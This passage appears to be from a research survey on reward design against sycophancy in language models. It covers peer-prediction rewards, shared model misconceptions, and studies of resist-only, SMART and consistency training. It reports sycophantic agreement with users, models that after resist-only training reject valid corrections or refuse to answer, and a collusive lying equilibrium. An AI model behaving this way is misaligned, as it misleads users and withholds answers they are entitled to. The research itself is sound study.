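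The prediction score pulls the predictions towards 30%, and once they get there, A and B earn the same. The reward is safe only if the predictions adjust before the answers move far. Mytsyk and colleagues expected the predictions to adjust in time, with a brief rise in sycophancy while they did. Sycophancy rose early in training in four of the five runs that used parts of the serum. With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

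### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Qiu and colleagues use a form of peer prediction that doesn't ask for percentages. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model is to have given its answer. It then reads another model's answer and estimates again. The score of the answer it read is

ln(probability after reading it) − ln(probability before).

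If the probability rises from 20% to 40%, the score is 0.69. An honest, informative answer should help more than a made-up one, because the expert learns something about the question from it, and therefore about what others are likely to write.

To train a model, they generated answers with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, then used DPO on 120,000 pairs of answers to teach it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. Earlier fine-tuning had made the model deceptive. The new training restored most of the truthfulness it had lost, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the model's size. Training on a judge's verdicts worked less well, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

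Peer prediction's advantage over a judge was greatest when the models being scored were much larger than the one scoring them. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the sizes differed by a factor of more than 100. A small expert can do this without having the right answer because it only has to detect that one text makes another more likely.

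This is good evidence that peer prediction can make a model report what it already knows, but weaker evidence that it helps with unpopular truths. Suppose the expert gives a 60% chance that another model will answer 3 to the rolling-circle question, and lowers it to 40% after reading a bare "4". If the other model answers 3, the correct answer scores −0.41. An explanation of why people are tempted to say 3 might score better, because it would help the expert predict that mistake.

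### Whether a model's samples behave like respondents

The guarantees of honesty assume that respondents share a *prior*, meaning the same beliefs before each sees their own evidence. People seldom do, but samples from one model come close because they use the same settings and prompt. For models with different priors, Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still nearly optimal if there are enough participants and experts. But their formula requires about 1,500 of each to guarantee with 95% probability that nobody can gain more than 0.1 by lying, when there are four possible answers and moderate disagreement (both of the formula's measures of variation set to 1). Their training used four participants, so the evidence that it works comes from the experiment rather than this proof.

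The respondents' differences also have to be informative. When one astronomer measures stellar positions and another studies the motions of planets, each has evidence that the other lacks. But when one of a model's samples answers B, it is only evidence of how often the model answers B, not a new observation of the world. Mytsyk and colleagues accept that their reward favours what the model believes, so if the belief is wrong, training would preserve the error. Once fine-tuning has made all the samples alike, there are no differences left to learn from.

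A third assumption is that respondents don't collude. People would have to agree on a strategy, but samples from one model share the same weights, so every update changes them together. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in large groups a common answering rule can't earn a higher information score than honesty, but it can earn the same score. For example, the scores would not change if every response gave the opposite of what the model believed. To rule this out, Mytsyk and colleagues rely on an ordinary model starting out mostly honest and having to pass through lower-scoring mixtures of honest and false answers before it lies systematically.

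Unanimity is a more practical danger. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. The information score can also reward movement toward unanimity. If all the responses answer A but predict that only 90% will, each gets 0.11 from the information score. The full score cancels this with a prediction penalty of the same size, which is another reason to keep both parts.

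### When all the models share a mistake

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) object in *Consensus Is Not Verification* that language models share misconceptions. They found that polling models did not consistently improve accuracy and could amplify shared errors. The agents in the ten-trader market were also mostly wrong on the same questions.

Mytsyk and colleagues reply that this is a reason to reward surprise instead of agreement. They cite Goel (2023), who found that surprisingly likely answers from language models were more truthful on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Rewarding surprise helps if some samples contain the truth and the model underestimates how many, but not if every sample repeats the misconception.

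No reward that depends only on respondents' answers and predictions can always distinguish a correct unpopular answer from a false one. Suppose 10% of respondents to one question are astronomers who say that the earth moves, and 10% of respondents to another question say that it is flat. If everyone predicted 5% for each answer, the reward must treat the two answers alike, even though only the first is true.

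Another reply is to use different models, whose errors may differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement across models to choose among one model's candidate answers. On seven benchmarks, this was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than a vote among the model's own answers, and the paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors. In its analysis, however, the models' shared mistakes set a floor on the error rate. That floor is probably higher for popular misconceptions than for slips in a calculation, because different models can all learn the misconceptions from the same human writing.

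Getting below the floor requires evidence from outside the group. TRUER's labelled questions provide some, because the judge learns from cases in which the majority was wrong. Whether this helps on new questions depends on whether the judge can recognise similar mistakes in them. For Llama on AMC 2023, a judge trained only on MATH-500 problems raised the share of correct rewards from 61.5% to 89.5%, but both datasets contain mathematics problems. Shen and colleagues did not test the judge on open-ended questions, where a shared misconception would be harder to detect.

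## Training against sycophancy and the risk of overcorrection

A user who disagrees with a model may have evidence that the model lacks, or may be wrong. Developers can train a model against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, but several studies have found that this training can also make the model reject many valid corrections.

The unpopular answer can also come from the user. If Copernicus had argued his case in 1543 to a language model trained to resist users, it might have kept repeating what most astronomers thought.

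### Testing both directions

A fair test includes cases where the user disputes a correct answer by asserting a wrong one, and cases where the user replaces the model's wrong answer with the right one. The model should keep its answer in the first case and switch in the second. The Bayesian Truth Serum study did not test whether models do this.

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) built a test from trivia questions, with equal numbers of cases where the model should resist persuasion and cases where it should accept it. They trained some models only to resist wrong claims and others to also accept right ones.

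| Model and training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B, resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral 7B, both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

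Training Mistral only to resist users raised its score by 39 points when the user was wrong but lowered it by 43 points when the user was right. Llama did worse in both cases, perhaps because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

A one-sided test could have hidden this. Before training, Llama's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% when the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" to its answers. After resist-only training, it fell by only 0.4 points, but the model had been right just 44% of the time before the challenge.

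### SMART's reward and results

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested for overcorrection on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. They added a message in which the user suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. After supervised training to disagree with mistaken users, three 7-billion-parameter models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

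The untrained models accepted 60.9% to 75.2% when prompted to think step by step. The supervised versions were 27 to 40 percentage points lower. The prompt may account for part of that gap, and the paper gives no acceptance rate for the untrained models answering directly.

The researchers' own method, SMART, trains the model's reasoning. A search first collects many lines of reasoning for each question, trying more branches where the model is unsure. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

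sum over steps of (uncertainty before the step − uncertainty after it) + (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0).

Uncertainty here is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers. With two possible answers, it is 0.69 when they are equally likely, 0.61 when their probabilities are 70% and 30%, and 0 when the model is certain. The step rewards therefore add up to the total fall in entropy.

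This formula rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model in the running example starts with a credence of 0.3 in B and becomes certain through reasoning. It earns 0.61 for progress whether it ends up certain of A or of B. With the reward for correctness included, a certain right answer earns 1.61 and a certain wrong one earns 0.61, while a wrong answer given with unchanged uncertainty earns nothing. SMART rescales the step rewards, so the real amounts differ. Rewarding a rise in the probability of the correct answer would avoid this problem.

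SMART nevertheless did well in both directions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Correct when the user was wrong | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Supervised training against sycophancy | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Qwen was right 56.7% of the time with no misleading user, so SMART recovered most of the lost accuracy. With SMART, the other two models were right 43% and 48% of the time when the user was wrong, and they accepted 65% and 72% of right corrections. The step-by-step prompt had a high acceptance rate mainly because the model gave in to almost every user.

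### When the user brings evidence

The users in the SMART test gave no reason for their corrections, so one could argue that a model should ignore them. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models that were wrong a reason to change their answer, in the form of a reference note supporting the right one. When a model was right, their simulated user suggested a wrong answer without support.

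One study used DPO to train four small models to withstand pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected itself after reading a note also fell, by 53.7 points. When the user presented the same note as a personal view, the correction rate fell by 48.9 points.

The same training avoided this loss on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. There it cut giving in by 41.9 points and raised corrections by 9.6 points. Overall, the training reduced giving in for 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12, at least one measure of updating fell, sometimes by only a point or two. Training for both goals at once helped, but it still failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations.

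### Telling stubbornness from independence

A model that seldom gives in to users may be weighing their claims well, or it may be ignoring new information from anyone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted an answer when the user endorsed it and when a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook, endorsed it. For half the questions, the model had answered wrongly and the endorsed answer was right, while for the other half, the model had answered correctly and the endorsed answer was wrong.

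Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the reliable source's 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21% and 27% of the time. Since half the claims were right, Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the correct claims from reliable sources, and Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones. Opus 5 looks far more independent if we consider only how often each model adopted the user's answer.

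Sonnet 5's behaviour is easier to defend than that figure suggests. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out correct. Following a source one has good reason to trust can be reasonable even when the source is wrong.

The researchers then added system prompts telling the models not to defer to the user. The prompts didn't mention other sources, but the models also adopted the reliable source's position less often. Across the four frontier models tested, the drop in following the user correlated with the drop in following the source at 0.87. Across two open models, the correlation was 0.90, including tests that altered the models' internal activity. This means the two drops tend to be large or small together, though not necessarily equal, and the frontier figure comes from only four models and two prompts.

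An experiment on the open models suggests that giving in to users and accepting valid corrections share a cause. The researchers used only examples of sycophancy to pick 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, then set those weights to zero. The models gave in to users less and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

A developer has to vary the strength of the evidence to tell stubbornness from independence. An independent model should follow a source more often as the source becomes more reliable, while a stubborn one will hardly respond to the change.

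An overconfident model can also look independent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a claim moves it, measuring both in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. If a model gives its answer a probability of 70%, the log-odds in favor of that answer are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A claim for the other answer from someone who is right 80% of the time should move the model by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which is enough to change its answer. If fine-tuning has inflated the model's confidence to 88%, the log-odds are 1.99, and the same claim no longer changes the answer even though the model gives it just as much weight.

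Some sycophancy, however, has little to do with weighing evidence. Yao and colleagues found that models already deferred to claims after pretraining, and deferred more when a claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer when a user merely objected came largely from later training. When the objection named another answer, most tuned models gave up confident answers as readily as uncertain ones. In principle, a reward could remove that habit without making a model less responsive to good evidence.

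Training against sycophancy may need to start before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families and found that supervised fine-tuning had already produced at least 92% of the sycophancy present after preference training.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer as it would have done without the user's hint. In the simplest version, a developer does the following:

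1. Ask the model a question without a hint and save its answer.
2. Add a hint to the question, such as "I like answer A".
3. Train the model to give the saved answer to the question with the hint.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared this with a version that matches the model's internal activity instead of its words. Both reduced sycophancy with little or no loss of general accuracy. With the activity-matching version, Gemma 2 2B avoided wrong suggestions in 64% of cases, up from 49%. But they tested sycophancy only with wrong suggestions, and they warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

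The method needs no answer key, which is convenient but also its main weakness. If the saved answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat it even when the hint is right, and a perfectly consistent model would do so every time.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a version of consistency training that matches only how often the model gives the hinted answer, because copying whole responses can teach a model to stop mentioning a hint that still influences it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested this and three other versions on two small models. They took questions that a model got wrong without a hint, then hinted at either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed both kinds of hint more than half the time. Training reduced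 both rates by about the same amount. The drop for right hints ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

The models had reason to ignore these hints, which came without explanations and, in training, named a wrong answer 80% of the time, about as often as random guesses would. But the models had not learned to recognise good hints. Gupta and colleagues also tried using an answer key to correct the saved answers when the hint was right. With this change, right hints still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones on Gemma, and the training no longer clearly made Llama less likely to follow wrong hints.

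The models in that study answered with a single letter, and longer replies may change the result. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. When a model can reason first, even a challenge that contains no information can prompt it to correct itself.

### Rewarding the right answer after the challenge

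It is safer to apply the plain 1-or-0 reward to the answer the model gives after the challenge. The user should be right in half of the training cases and wrong in the other half. The last column of this table shows what happens without that balance.

| What the model does | User wrong, model was right | User right, model was wrong | Average, balanced cases | Average, user wrong in 80% of cases |
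|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Never yields | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Yields at random half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judges correctly 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the user is wrong in half the cases, a model that judges each case better than chance earns more reward than one that always yields or one that never yields. If the user is wrong in 80% of cases, a model that never yields earns more than one that judges correctly 75% of the time. In general, if the user is wrong in a share w of cases, a model that judges each case must be right more often than both w and 1 − w to earn more than the other two. This threshold is lowest when w is one half.

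Training only on cases in which the user is right causes the opposite problem. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set of arithmetic problems in which the model confirms users' correct answers. Models trained on it learn to confirm wrong answers too.

Balancing examples of resistance and acceptance takes work. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to discard some examples of resistance because they outnumbered examples of acceptance. A model also makes fewer mistakes for users to correct as it improves during training.

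Extra bonuses can undo the balance. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions with claims such as "90% of people choose X", which were right half the time. They rewarded correct answers and added a bonus when the crowd was wrong. They also penalized models for following a wrong crowd, by the same amount as the bonus, and separately for answering incorrectly when the crowd was right.

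Suppose there are two answers and each of these extras is worth 1 point. If c is the model's credence in the crowd's answer, that answer scores 2c − 1 on average and the unpopular answer scores 2 − 3c. The unpopular answer scores higher on average when c is below 0.6, so a model would choose it whenever its credence in that answer is above 0.4. Doubling the penalty for contradicting the crowd when it is right moves the threshold back to 0.5.

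On the validation set, training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.3% to 78.3% when it was given a correct claim, from 63.3% to 68.7% when given an incorrect one, and from 66.2% to 80.8% when given none. The trained model was slightly less accurate with a correct claim than with no claim. This might reflect slight contrarianism, but with only 246 questions it could be chance.

Balanced cases teach a model that a bare assertion carries no information. That is too sceptical when the user is a specialist, so the training cases should also vary how reliable the person is. Suppose a model holds its answer with credence p, and a source that is right with probability r independently asserts the only other answer. The odds in favour of switching are

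((1 − p)/p) × (r/(1 − r)),

which exceed 1 exactly when r is greater than p. In the running example, a model with a credence of 0.3 in B holds A at 0.7. If a source that is right 80% of the time says B, its credence in B should rise to 0.63 and it should switch. If the source says A only because most people do, the rule doesn't apply, because the model has already weighed the majority's opinion and would be counting it twice.

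In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on this rule. They first tried ordinary preference training, where a single setting controlled how much the model learned to update. Raising this setting increased acceptance of reliable sources from 0% to 97%, but reduced rejection of sources no better than a coin toss from 85% to 0%. They then used examples that stated each source's reliability, with the preferred answer depending on whether r exceeded p. After this training, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. Supervised imitation of the same answers reached only 50%.

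The trained model still kept its own answer slightly too often, switching only when r exceeded p by about 0.1. It also relied on the reliability that the source claimed in its message, even when a separate record contradicted the claim. A user could therefore get it to switch by claiming to be right 95% of the time, unless its training also rewarded checking such claims against the record.
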